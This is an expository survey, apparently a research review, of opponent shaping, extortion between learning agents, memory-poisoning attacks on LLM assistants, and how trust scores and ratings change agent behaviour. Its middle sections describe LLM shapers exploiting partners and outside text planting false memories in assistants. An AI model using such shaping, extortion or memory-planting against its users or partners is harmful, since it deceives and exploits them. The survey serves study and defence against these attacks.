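In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its settings to favour those that score higher. When two such programs play each other, each usually treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such a program a naive learner. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round.

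Their alternative, LOLA, looks one learning step ahead. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how each player plays, and V₁ and V₂ the total payoffs the players can expect. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA player adjusts θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step, a change of size η in the direction that raises the partner's payoff. That direction depends on θ₁, because the partner's payoff depends on how the first player responds. The first player can therefore influence what the partner learns.

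A simple case shows how. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability a after the partner defects and a + ρ after it cooperates, so that ρ is the shaper's reciprocity. A partner that cooperates at a steady rate q then earns, on average,

−2 − q + 2(a + ρq) = −2 + 2a + (2ρ − 1)q.

Learning drives q towards 1 if ρ is more than 1/2, because the partner then earns more by cooperating more, and towards 0 if ρ is less than 1/2. A shaper that plays tit-for-tat (a = 0, ρ = 1) teaches its partner to cooperate, and both earn −1. A shaper that sets a = 0 and ρ = 0.6 also teaches its partner to cooperate every time, but the partner earns only −1.8 while the shaper earns −0.6. This is extortion, because the partner does slightly better than under mutual defection and the shaper takes most of the gain.

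Two LOLA players facing each other mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned −1.06 on average. In a separate comparison, a LOLA player earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, so the naive learner gained from being shaped, though less than its shaper did.

LOLA has two weaknesses that matter outside the laboratory. First, in its basic form, it reads the partner's settings directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that inferred the settings from the partner's moves, in a game where players should leave coins of the other's colour alone. About 60% of the coins these players picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80% when they could read the settings. Second, LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because a LOLA player expects to shape others without having to adapt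 to being shaped.

Newer methods need much less access. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rule for updating a player's policy that uses only the moves the player sees and the player's own payoffs. The rule had the highest average score in tournaments across five games, although some of its rivals could observe their opponents' policies or settings. A shaper may need little more information than any trading partner can see.

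### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted shaping to language models. LOLA's calculation is impractical for models with billions of weights, so its method, ShapeLLM, learns by trial and error. Both players ran on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and answered with a single token.

Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner was a naive learner that saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated its weights only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes. It could therefore learn to accept a loss in the first episode if that changed the partner in a way that raised the shaper's payoff in the fourth. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome in the trial, which gave it indirect evidence of how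 the partner was changing.

The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, and the swerver gets 1. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. In the stag hunt, players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer and pays 3 or 1, depending on the other player's choice. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

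| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player could earn at most 4, by defecting against a cooperator, so the exploitation was almost complete. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again. The partner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its training had left it with a very poor response rule. This may be because a learner that has almost stopped defecting rarely finds out that defecting would earn more.

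In the last two rows, shaping helped both sides. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. For the bonus game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner learned to cooperate and earned almost three times as much as before. The same method could therefore harm or benefit a partner, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

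The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes within each episode, both players still ended up defecting. But the results come from one small model, and the researchers tuned the shaper's training separately for different games and partners. In the final tests, each shaper played the partner it had trained with, so they don't show whether it could shape a new one.

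### Which changes need new weights

ShapeLLM's partner could see only one past round, so any longer-lasting change had to be in its weights. If the weights had been fixed, the shaper could have exploited the partner's existing response rule but not taught it a worse one. The purchasing agent could be shaped this way if its developer regularly retrained it on logs of its dealings with suppliers. Garcia Segura and colleagues raise the same concern about models that keep learning from their interactions.

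A trained partner can exploit an agent whose weights are fixed. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning in three games, and all of them became greedy. The greedy agents exploited GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort and, in the researchers' judgement, cooperated too readily. But a partner can exploit a generous agent without changing it, so this exploitation need not involve shaping.

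An agent with fixed weights can still shape others. Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an agent's moves affect its partner's payoffs as well as its own. These agents cooperated but punished greed. When the researchers fixed one agent's weights and let a naive learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The tit-for-tat player in the earlier calculation has the same effect, because its rule never changes and its partner profits most by learning to cooperate.

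### How adapting within a game leads to extortion, and then to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied players that adapt to a partner during a single game. The players were small recurrent networks, not language models. Such networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of it forward. They played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could use the entire history. Each payoff was 2 higher than in Foerster and colleagues' version, so players scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

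The researchers first trained a player against a wide range of simple opponents, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The player had no information about which opponent it faced. To do well, it had to work out the opponent's rule from the early rounds of a game and then choose the best response, which it learned to do. This ability, called in-context co-player inference, keeps working after the weights are fixed.

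They then fixed this player's weights and trained a second player against it. The second player learned to extort the first by making cooperation that player's best response while keeping a larger share of the gains. The second player earned about 0.9 per round with one training method and about 1.25 with another. Because the first player's weights were fixed, the second could influence it only through the history of the game. This step is the most relevant to an agent with fixed weights and a memory.

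Next, the researchers let two extorting players train against each other. Each player pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and the weight updates between games reinforced the change. The earlier calculation suggests that this happened because each player faced an extorter with a reciprocity above 1/2, and so earned more by cooperating more.

Weis and colleagues combined these conditions. Learning players spent half their games with random simple opponents and half with other learners, and the learners came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told the players whom they were facing, or removed the simple opponents, the players ended up defecting. Cooperation therefore depended on the players having to infer a partner's rule. With one of the two training methods, however, some pairs of extorting players began to cooperate and later fell back into defection.

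Weis and colleagues think large models could learn to cooperate with each other, because they already learn in context and train on varied material. But in their experiments, lasting cooperation depended on updating both players' weights. A deployed agent with fixed weights can still adapt to its partner, which exposes it to extortion, but it doesn't get the later training that turned mutual extortion into cooperation.

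There is little direct evidence about how language models with fixed weights fare against such partners. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a seeker-hider game against an opponent that predicts how others learn. A version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while one with 72 billion scored −13.0 and −16.1. These results give no reason to assume that size protects a model, but they don't show that larger models are easier to exploit either, because differences in prompts and running conditions make comparisons between the open models unreliable.

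In theory, some ways of learning are safer from manipulation than others. A learner is called no-regret if, in the long run, it does about as well as it would have done by repeating the best single action against the moves its partner actually made. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that learners with only this guarantee tend to be open to manipulation. This is because the guarantee takes the partner's moves as given, while a partner trying to shape the learner chooses those moves with the learner's responses in mind. A stricter condition requires that the learner could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of its actions with another. When the payoffs are known, a partner cannot get more out of a learner that meets this condition than it could by openly committing to a strategy in advance.

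*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that a near-optimal plan for steering a learner can be very hard to compute, even for a partner who knows the learner's update rule. This offers limited protection, because a partner can profit from a plan that is far from optimal. Language models that adapt in context have neither guarantee.

### Planted memories

Shaping an agent through play can take many rounds, and it leaves an accurate record. A partner or an outsider may instead try to put something false in the agent's memory. A planted memory is an entry that someone causes an agent to store in order to change its later behaviour. It can have the same effect as an error the agent stored by accident and then copied, but someone chose its content.

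The risk follows from how memory works. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the memory after session t is

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where τₜ is the record of the session and U is whatever the software does to update its memory. The next session draws on Mₜ. Text from an outside source becomes part of τₜ when the agent reads it, so it can influence later sessions in which the agent never sees the source again. The effects can also build up over several sessions. The attackers in the benchmark cannot change the user's requests, the agent's basic instructions or the memory software.

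*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside material could lead assistants based on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save invented facts about their users. These facts affected later behaviour when they became relevant, especially if the assistant could use tools. A rater who tested the assistant on other subjects might therefore notice nothing wrong. Ordinary use does not reliably remove such entries either. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted entries remained effective after 10 to 40 further rounds of harmless conversation.

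Defences are at an early stage. In *Hidden in Memory*, telling a model to be careful about what it saves worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted to the instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing protections against hostile instructions in an agent's input cover only some attacks on memory. Another approach checks whether a memory is consistent with the reasoning in related ones, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this cannot work for a memory that stores only facts, because there is no reasoning to compare.

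*Hidden in Memory* got better results by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise planted content. The best probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen planted example higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes transferred only partly from one model to another, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.85 at best. They also require access to the model's activations, which the company running the model may have but a supplier trading with the agent does not.

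Recording where each memory came from would help against planted entries. If the purchasing agent has a note that a supplier's boxes need no counting, the developer can check whether it came from the clinic's staff or from an email from the supplier. Recording sources would do less to stop a supplier that earned the same note by filling thirty orders, because every record behind the note would be true.

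### When the partner is also the rater

A rater's dealings with an agent become part of the agent's history too, so a rater can shape it without meaning to. Take the agent from the earlier examples that cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, depending on the last round. With a rater who always cooperates, it cooperates 80% of the time. If the rater defects once as a test, the agent's chance of cooperating falls by 0.3 in the next round. Half of that drop carries over into each round that follows, so the total loss is

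0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6

cooperative moves. A rater who makes ten such tests in 100 rounds will see the agent cooperate about 74 times instead of 80. A rater who never defects gets a better result but learns nothing about how the agent treats a partner who cheats.

Agents that retaliate but rarely defect first are particularly likely to mislead a harsh rater. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and describes the models as "nice", "provocable" and "generous". A rater who opens by defecting may provoke a defection that a fairer partner would never have seen.

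Harsh treatment outside games can also change the views an agent expresses. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised technical documents in 3,680 sessions. In half of them, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. After these rejections, the models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in, by about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Neither the pay nor whether the manager was curt or respectful made a big difference, so a rater's manners may matter less than whether it rejects good work.

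Free Systems measured what the models said in surveys and did not test whether they worked less well or treated anyone differently. Some of the models' writing also showed that they recognised the situation as a study. The results are therefore weak evidence about conduct, but they suggest how one partner's treatment of an agent could affect the next partner. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easier version of the job. When the notes came from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected, the new agents showed a similar shift in attitude, although nobody had treated them badly.

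Good treatment can also have lasting effects. Liu and colleagues' models cooperated more after reading an invented history of cooperation, and ShapeLLM's partner learned to cooperate when its shaper had an incentive to encourage it. A supplier that always ships full boxes may therefore lead the purchasing agent to pay sooner, and then truthfully report that the agent pays promptly. Another supplier that begins by disputing every invoice may get late payments and report those just as truthfully. If the agent's notes describe suppliers in general, a third supplier's rating of the agent could reflect how the first two behaved.

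## Does trusting or rating an agent change how it behaves?

A supplier affects the purchasing agent both by shipping full or short boxes and by deciding how much to rely on it, for instance whether to ship before payment or demand a deposit. Trust scores are meant to guide that decision, so a score can change the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Experiments have found such effects in people. The evidence for language-model agents is less direct, because researchers have seen agents act on each other's scores and respond to how partners treat them, but mostly in separate experiments.

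### Trust that fulfils or defeats itself

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, argue that relying on an agent can change how trustworthy it is in that situation. Trust can be self-fulfilling, making good conduct more likely, or self-defeating, making it less likely.

A supplier's trust or distrust can lead a purchasing agent to behave as the supplier expected. Suppose one supplier trusts the agent, so it ships at once and bills later. The boxes arrive on time and the agent pays on time. Another supplier distrusts the agent, so it demands a deposit and holds the boxes until the money clears. The agent records that this supplier delivers late, and disputes its next bill.

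Trusting an agent can also lead to more errors if people stop checking its work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of a clinic's orders, and staff check every order and correct eight in ten of the faulty ones. Suppliers then receive correct orders 98% of the time. If the staff conclude that the agent is reliable and stop checking, the rate falls to 90%.

The staff wrongly credited the agent with a record that was partly their own work. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that the truster must first decide what caused an outcome, and they reject the rule that success raises trust and failure lowers it. If a payment was late because the bank's computers were down, the truster learns little about the agent from the delay. If it was late because of an old dispute, the truster learns something about how the agent will treat this supplier, but much less about how it will treat others. The beta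 score only counts good and bad outcomes, so it ignores their causes.

### People who believe they are trusted

Trust responsiveness is people's tendency to honour trust because they believe they are trusted. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) tested for it at Oxford with 80 people, half trusters and half trustees. In each of four rounds, a truster decided whether to trust a trustee, while the trustee, without seeing that choice, decided whether to honour or break the trust. If the truster trusted and the trustee honoured the trust, each gained £3. If the trustee broke it, the trustee gained £4.50 and the truster lost £3.

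Before choosing, each truster stated the probability that the trustee would honour the trust. The trustee saw the average probability stated by the other three trusters in the session, then guessed what their own truster had stated. The researchers did not show trustees their own truster's answer, because a truster who expected it to be shown would have had a reason to exaggerate.

The game had three versions, which differed only in what the players got if the truster withheld trust. The last three rows of the table are percentages, and the last two of these come from a statistical model fitted to the trustees' choices.

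| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs without trust (truster, trustee) | £0, £3 | £0, £0 | −£1.50, £0 |
| Trustees who chose to honour trust | 27 | 40 | 52 |
| Estimate if the trustee guesses 0% confidence | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Estimate if the trustee guesses 100% confidence | 21 | 70 | 92 |

A truster's confidence made a large difference in two versions and none in the third, the gratuitous version. There, a trustee who honoured trust earned no more than if the truster had withheld it, so being trusted was no favour. In the other two versions it was a favour, and in one of these, the needy version, the truster also had a loss to avoid. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that people dislike disappointing someone they sympathise with or respect. They add that a trustee without that regard may feel taken for granted, and high confidence could then backfire.

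The trustees' guesses were not assigned at random, so their relation to the trustees' choices could have another explanation. People who already mean to honour trust may assume that others expect it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would produce the same relation in all three versions, but the relation differed. That is a fair answer, though a cleaner test would have related the choices directly to the average that each trustee saw, because trustees had no control over it. The correlation between that average and the guesses was only 0.47.

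Later work mostly supports this. Guerra and Zizzo, in *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, found trust responsiveness whether or not the experimenters asked people about their beliefs, so the questions probably didn't cause it. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?*, studied mistrust and found that most receivers in a trust game returned less to senders who had low expectations of them. But Cohen and Isaac (2020), in *Trust Does Beget Trustworthiness and Also Begets Trust in Others*, describe the evidence from trust games as surprisingly inconclusive. They therefore tested the idea again and, as their title indicates, found support for it.

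A partner's expectations could affect a language model's choices even if the model doesn't feel guilt, because text about those expectations could influence it like any other input. Experiments with people can't establish whether this happens in a given model, or in which direction.

### When both sides rate each other

When traders rate each other and can see the ratings they received, a trader who gets a bad rating may give one in return, whatever the other side did. Fear of this retaliatory feedback can distort a trader's record even if retaliation rarely happens.

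Suppose 10 deals out of 100 go badly and half of the dissatisfied partners don't leave a rating, to protect their own. The record then has 90 good outcomes and 5 bad ones, which gives a beta score of 0.94 instead of the 0.89 it would be if everyone had reported. The remaining bad ratings are also harder to interpret, because some are retaliation for a rating rather than a response to a bad deal.

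If a market hides both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs, neither trader can use its rating of that deal to retaliate. But a buyer's agent with a memory can still save the supplier's rating once it appears, and pay that supplier late next time.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank's credit model is an example, since loan applicants change how they use their credit cards to get a better result from it. In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, the response depends on the applicants' present situation as well as on the model. In simplified notation,

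D(t+1) = T(D(t), h),

where D(t) describes the population at time t, h is the predictor in use and T is the rule by which the population responds. For a trust model, D would be the agent's current conduct and h the way raters turn its record into a score. An earlier version of the theory left out D(t) on the right, so that people responded only to the latest predictor and their history had no effect.

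The institution then retrains its predictor on the new population, the population responds again, and so on. The process can come to rest at what Brown and colleagues call a stable pair, a population D\* and a predictor h\* that satisfy two conditions:

- T(D\*, h\*) = D\*, so the population stops changing while this predictor is in use.
- No other predictor has a smaller average error on D\*, so there is no reason to retrain.

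Retraining reaches a stable pair of population and predictor if the population's response is weak enough. Suppose that when the current population or the predictor changes by some amount, the next population changes by at most ε times that amount. How small ε must be depends on how the institution measures error. For squared error, ε must be below 1/2.

One of Brown and colleagues' examples shows where the 1/2 comes from. Every member of a population has the same outcome y, and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εh, where h is the predicted value. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the last outcome, so h = y and the next outcome is 1 + 2εy. If ε is 0.25, the outcome settles at 2 wherever it starts. If ε is 0.6, each change is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the outcome never settles. Without the εy term, it would settle for any ε below 1. History makes this feedback loop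 less stable because the population reacts to the prediction and also carries over its own past, which earlier predictions have pushed in the same direction. A language-model agent's persistence could have the same effect.

When the conditions hold, Brown and colleagues prove that every stable pair is close to the best result the institution could achieve with any strategy. Retraining is then a sensible policy even though it doesn't account for its own influence. But the conditions rule out abrupt responses, such as the cut-offs that people often apply to trust scores.

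### One agent with two accurate scores

Suppose suppliers trust the purchasing agent if its beta score is at least 0.5 and otherwise demand a deposit. The agent behaves well 90% of the time when trusted and 20% when not.

Consider two identical copies of the agent. One has two good outcomes and one bad, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. The other has one good outcome and two bad, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. Suppliers trust only the first copy. If it then behaves well in 90 of its next 100 dealings, and the second copy does so in 20 of its next 100, their scores become 93/105 (0.89) and 22/105 (0.21). If those rates continue, the scores will approach 0.9 and 0.2.

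Each score then looks accurate. Anyone who checks the second score against new dealings will find that the agent behaves well about 20% of the time. Both outcomes are also stable pairs by Brown and colleagues' definition, because nothing is pushing the conduct or the score to change. Yet the two copies are the same agent, and the second copy's suppliers could have seen good conduct 90% of the time if they had trusted it.

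Luck can move a copy from one path to the other. An agent's lead is its number of good outcomes minus its number of bad ones, and its score is at least 0.5 exactly when its lead is zero or more. While suppliers trust the agent, each outcome raises the lead by one with probability 0.9 and lowers it by one with probability 0.1, so the chance that the lead ever falls below its present level is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. While they distrust it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the chance that the lead ever rises above its present level is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

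A new agent has a lead of zero, so suppliers start by trusting it. Let L be the probability that it ends up distrusted for good. For that to happen, its lead must first drop to −1, which has probability 1/9. From there it either never recovers, with probability 3/4, or returns to zero and faces the same risk again:

L = 1/9 × (3/4 + L/4), so that L = 3/35, or about 8.6%.

About one in twelve of these agents would therefore end with a score near 0.2, although all of them are identical. If the first dealing goes badly, the probability of ending there rises to 3/4 + L/4, or 77%. It is also 77% for the copy that started at 0.4, but only about 1% for the copy that started at 0.6.

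The cut-off creates the two outcomes. A change in the score from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the rate of good conduct by 70 percentage points, a far stronger response than Brown and colleagues' conditions allow. If each supplier instead trusts the agent with a probability equal to its score s, the agent behaves well at a rate of 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.7s. Whatever its starting point, the score then settles where s = 0.2 + 0.7s, at about 0.67. This gradual response removes the trap, but suppliers still distrust the agent a third of the time, which keeps its rate of good conduct below 90%.

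If trusting an agent makes it less reliable, trust may never settle at a stable level. In the clinic example, staff checks raised the rate of correct orders from 90% to 98%. If staff check only when the agent's recent score is below 95%, the score climbs towards 98% while they check, and they stop. The score then falls towards 90%, and they start again. The average over the whole period would be about 95%, but the agent's true rate is always either 90% or 98%.

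### Reputation among language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents. After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and adds a score from −1 to 1. Agents can also gossip, and the listener then revises its own assessment of the agent being discussed. Agents use these assessments to decide which others to stay connected to.

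Each agent also writes a self-reputation, its view of how others see it, in the same format. It bases this on a description of its character, the latest encounter and its previous self-reputation. The agent stores the text in its database, and the text guides its later behaviour. Ren and colleagues wanted agents to behave well in order to keep a good reputation.

Agents played three games with and without RepuNet: the prisoner's dilemma, a game about sharing resources, and an investment game similar to the trust game. In all three, cooperation broke down without RepuNet and survived with it. Removing any one component lowered cooperation. The results are good evidence that reputation as a whole changes how such groups behave. They are weaker evidence about the effect of being rated, because RepuNet also lets agents avoid bad partners, and because the agents never see what others have written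 about them. An agent's self-reputation is its own guess, and an agent that exploits others might well write itself a flattering one.

A score can change how an agent behaves even if the agent never sees it, because partners may treat the agent differently. Jung and colleagues' reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. Consider the earlier example agent, with cooperation probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. If its partners cooperate at a steady rate c regardless of what it does, its own long-run cooperation rate is 0.2 + 0.6c. A difference of 0.53 in c therefore changes that rate by about 32 percentage points. If the agent is given a low score by mistake, it will cooperate less as a result, and its record will soon seem to justify the score.

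That calculation combines a measured response with a hypothetical agent. It also assumes that partners keep acting on the score for many rounds, whereas the strangers in Jung and colleagues' study met only once. It shows that moderate reciprocity is enough to make a score partly self-fulfilling, but not how often this happens.

### Trust scores in repeated negotiations

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents explicit trust scores and observed how the agents used them. Five parties negotiated over a project such as a network of freight depots. They had to settle five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted no deal. The other four were honest, but one or two of them had instructions to bargain hard.

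The same parties played 20 games together, each with a new project. Transcripts did not carry over, so each party's private scores for the others were its only memory of them. In one condition, the agents counted good and bad actions, and a program used the counts to compute a beta score that gave less weight to older evidence. In another, they rated each other on a fixed set of measures, and in a third, they chose their own criteria.

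The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which newer versions have since replaced. By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever method they used. The table shows how often, in percent, the parties reached a deal when the agents chose their own criteria. "Guidance" is an instruction on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

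| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Agents' own scores, no guidance | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Agents' own scores, with guidance | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |

Scores without guidance never raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With guidance, agreement rose by 12 and 23 points for Grok, but for Gemini it rose only in the groups with one hard bargainer. Every game had at least seven possible deals that all four honest parties could have accepted, and they could have passed one without the saboteur's vote. Many games failed because both the saboteur and a hard bargainer rejected such a deal. The hard bargainer had usually identified whom to distrust but did not account for its own vote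 being decisive.

The scores changed how agents voted. Among offers that were better for the voter than no deal, agents' acceptance rate was between 9 and 40 percentage points higher for parties they trusted than for parties they distrusted. This is a sensible way to treat a saboteur, but agents also distrusted other parties. When Gemini used the fixed measures, fewer than a third of its votes on distrusted parties' proposals were on the saboteur's, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers.

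In that condition, distrust could lead to more distrust. One of the five measures is the share of other parties that vote for a party's proposals. If other parties vote against an honest party because they distrust it, its next score falls even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Sarker and colleagues warn that low support may reflect a real conflict of interests rather than obstruction. They did not set out to measure this loop, so it is unclear how much it lowered the honest parties' scores.

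One of their checks bears on whether early distrust becomes permanent. They ran Grok with every trust score starting at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the agents reached deals in 51.5%, 53.5% and 53.5% of games. Starting trust had no clear effect on agreement, unlike in the two-outcome example. But each update kept only 70% of the old score, so after five games the starting value had a weight of 17% (0.7⁵) in the current score. A system that forgets more slowly, or where partners refuse to deal below some score, might not recover from early distrust as easily.

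### How an agent responds to a bad rating

Neither experiment tests how an agent behaves after learning that someone has rated it badly. Ren and colleagues' agents write their own self-reputations. Sarker and colleagues told agents with scores that the other parties were scoring them in the same way, but kept the scores private, so an agent could infer distrust only from votes and public statements. Free Systems' experiment comes closer, because rejecting adequate work without a reason amounts to a bad rating, but it measured only attitudes.

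A simple, direct test would start with copies of an agent that share the same memory state. Half of them, chosen at random, would be told that their last partner rated them 0.9, and the other half that it rated them 0.2. Each copy would then play a scripted partner that makes the same moves in every game, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups would come from the rating. Repeating the test with the partner who gave the rating and with a stranger would show whether the agent was retaliating or had changed more generally. An agent told that it has a poor record might try to repair it, or might behave as badly as the record suggests.

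### Ratings that decide what an agent remembers

A rating can also influence an agent by limiting its experiences. RepuNet's agents cut their links to partners with bad reputations, and Ren and colleagues saw exploitative agents become isolated while cooperative ones formed clusters. This protects the cooperators, but it leaves an isolated agent with few chances to show that it has changed and few examples of cooperation to learn from.

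Developers may also use ratings to choose which records an agent keeps. Suppose the purchasing agent pays half its invoices immediately and counts the boxes before paying the other half. Suppliers give a good rating to 90% of the immediate payments and 40% of the delayed ones. Each month, the developer keeps only the well-rated records as examples for the next month.

Out of 100 orders, the agent keeps 45 examples of paying at once and 20 of counting first. If it copies these examples in proportion, it will pay at once 45/65, or 69%, of the time in the second month. Each month's selection multiplies the ratio of immediate to delayed payments by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the share of immediate payments rises to 84% in the third month and 92% in the fourth. This happens because suppliers prefer to be paid quickly. None of them needs to be dishonest or have a plan, and the agent never sees a rating.

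The agent's score rises too. With these figures, the share of good ratings goes from 65% in the first month to about 86% in the fourth, while the clinic pays for more and more boxes that nobody has counted. Xiong and colleagues' agents improved when they kept only answers that matched a known correct one. Filtering by a supplier's ratings instead selects for whatever pleased the supplier, and a supplier that ships short has good reason to be pleased with an agent that doesn't count.

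## What does an ordinary reputation score get wrong about an agent that adapts to its raters?

A reputation score combines ratings from several raters into a trust score. It can mislead even if every rater is honest, nobody acts on the score and the agent follows the same response rule throughout. This happens when raters treat the agent differently and it treats them differently as a result.

### Two honest raters

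Take an agent that plays tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and keeps a separate memory for each partner. Rater A always cooperates, and over 20 rounds the agent cooperates with A every time. Rater B always defects, and over 20 rounds the agent cooperates with B once, in the opening round, and then defects 19 times. The beta formula gives these scores:

| Record | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Score |
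|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B's | 1 | 19 | 0.09 |
| Both pooled | 21 | 19 | 0.52 |

The agent will cooperate with a newcomer in every round if the newcomer does the same, but only in the first round if the newcomer always defects. A newcomer who sees the pooled score of 0.52 will expect the agent to cooperate about half the time, so the score is off by about 0.5 in both cases.

More evidence doesn't correct the score. After 40 rounds, 20 with each rater, the standard deviation around the pooled score is about 0.08. With 200 rounds per rater, it shrinks to about 0.025 and the score stays near 0.5. The model's estimate becomes more precise, but it still doesn't describe how the agent treats either rater.

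The pooled score depends mostly on who the raters were. The same agent scores 0.90 if nine raters behave like A and one like B, but 0.15 if one behaves like A and nine like B. An agent could therefore improve its score by moving to a market with kinder partners.

The pooled score also can't show which rater the agent treated well. Suppose the agent keeps one memory for all its partners and copies whatever the last one did. A and B take turns, with A going first. After A cooperates, the agent cooperates with B, and after B defects, it defects against A. Over 40 rounds it cooperates with B 20 times and with A only once. The agent now treats the defector well and the cooperator badly, but the pooled record again has 21 good outcomes and 19 bad ones, so the score is again 0.52.

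Real models are less regular than tit-for-tat, but some come close, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games.

### Forgetting old outcomes

Researchers have long known that agents change, so they usually give recent outcomes more weight. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. A sliding window keeps only the most recent n outcomes. A forgetting factor keeps all the outcomes but gives each one less weight as it gets older.

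With a forgetting factor r between 0 and 1, an outcome from k rounds ago has weight rᵏ. If m is the total weight of the good outcomes and n the total weight of the bad ones, the score is

(m + 1) / (m + n + 2).

ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with r = 0.5. After five good outcomes, the ordinary beta score is 0.86 and the discounted score is 0.75. One bad outcome then lowers the ordinary score to 0.75 and the discounted score to 0.50. The discounted score responds faster, which helps if the agent has changed but misleads if the bad outcome was an accident.

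Suppose the two raters' 40 rounds go into one record, with r = 0.9. If B came last, the 19 bad outcomes have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 8.65. The 21 good outcomes are older, and their weights add up to only 1.20. The score is 2.20/11.85, or 0.19. If A came last, the score is 0.83.

| Method | B last | A last | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
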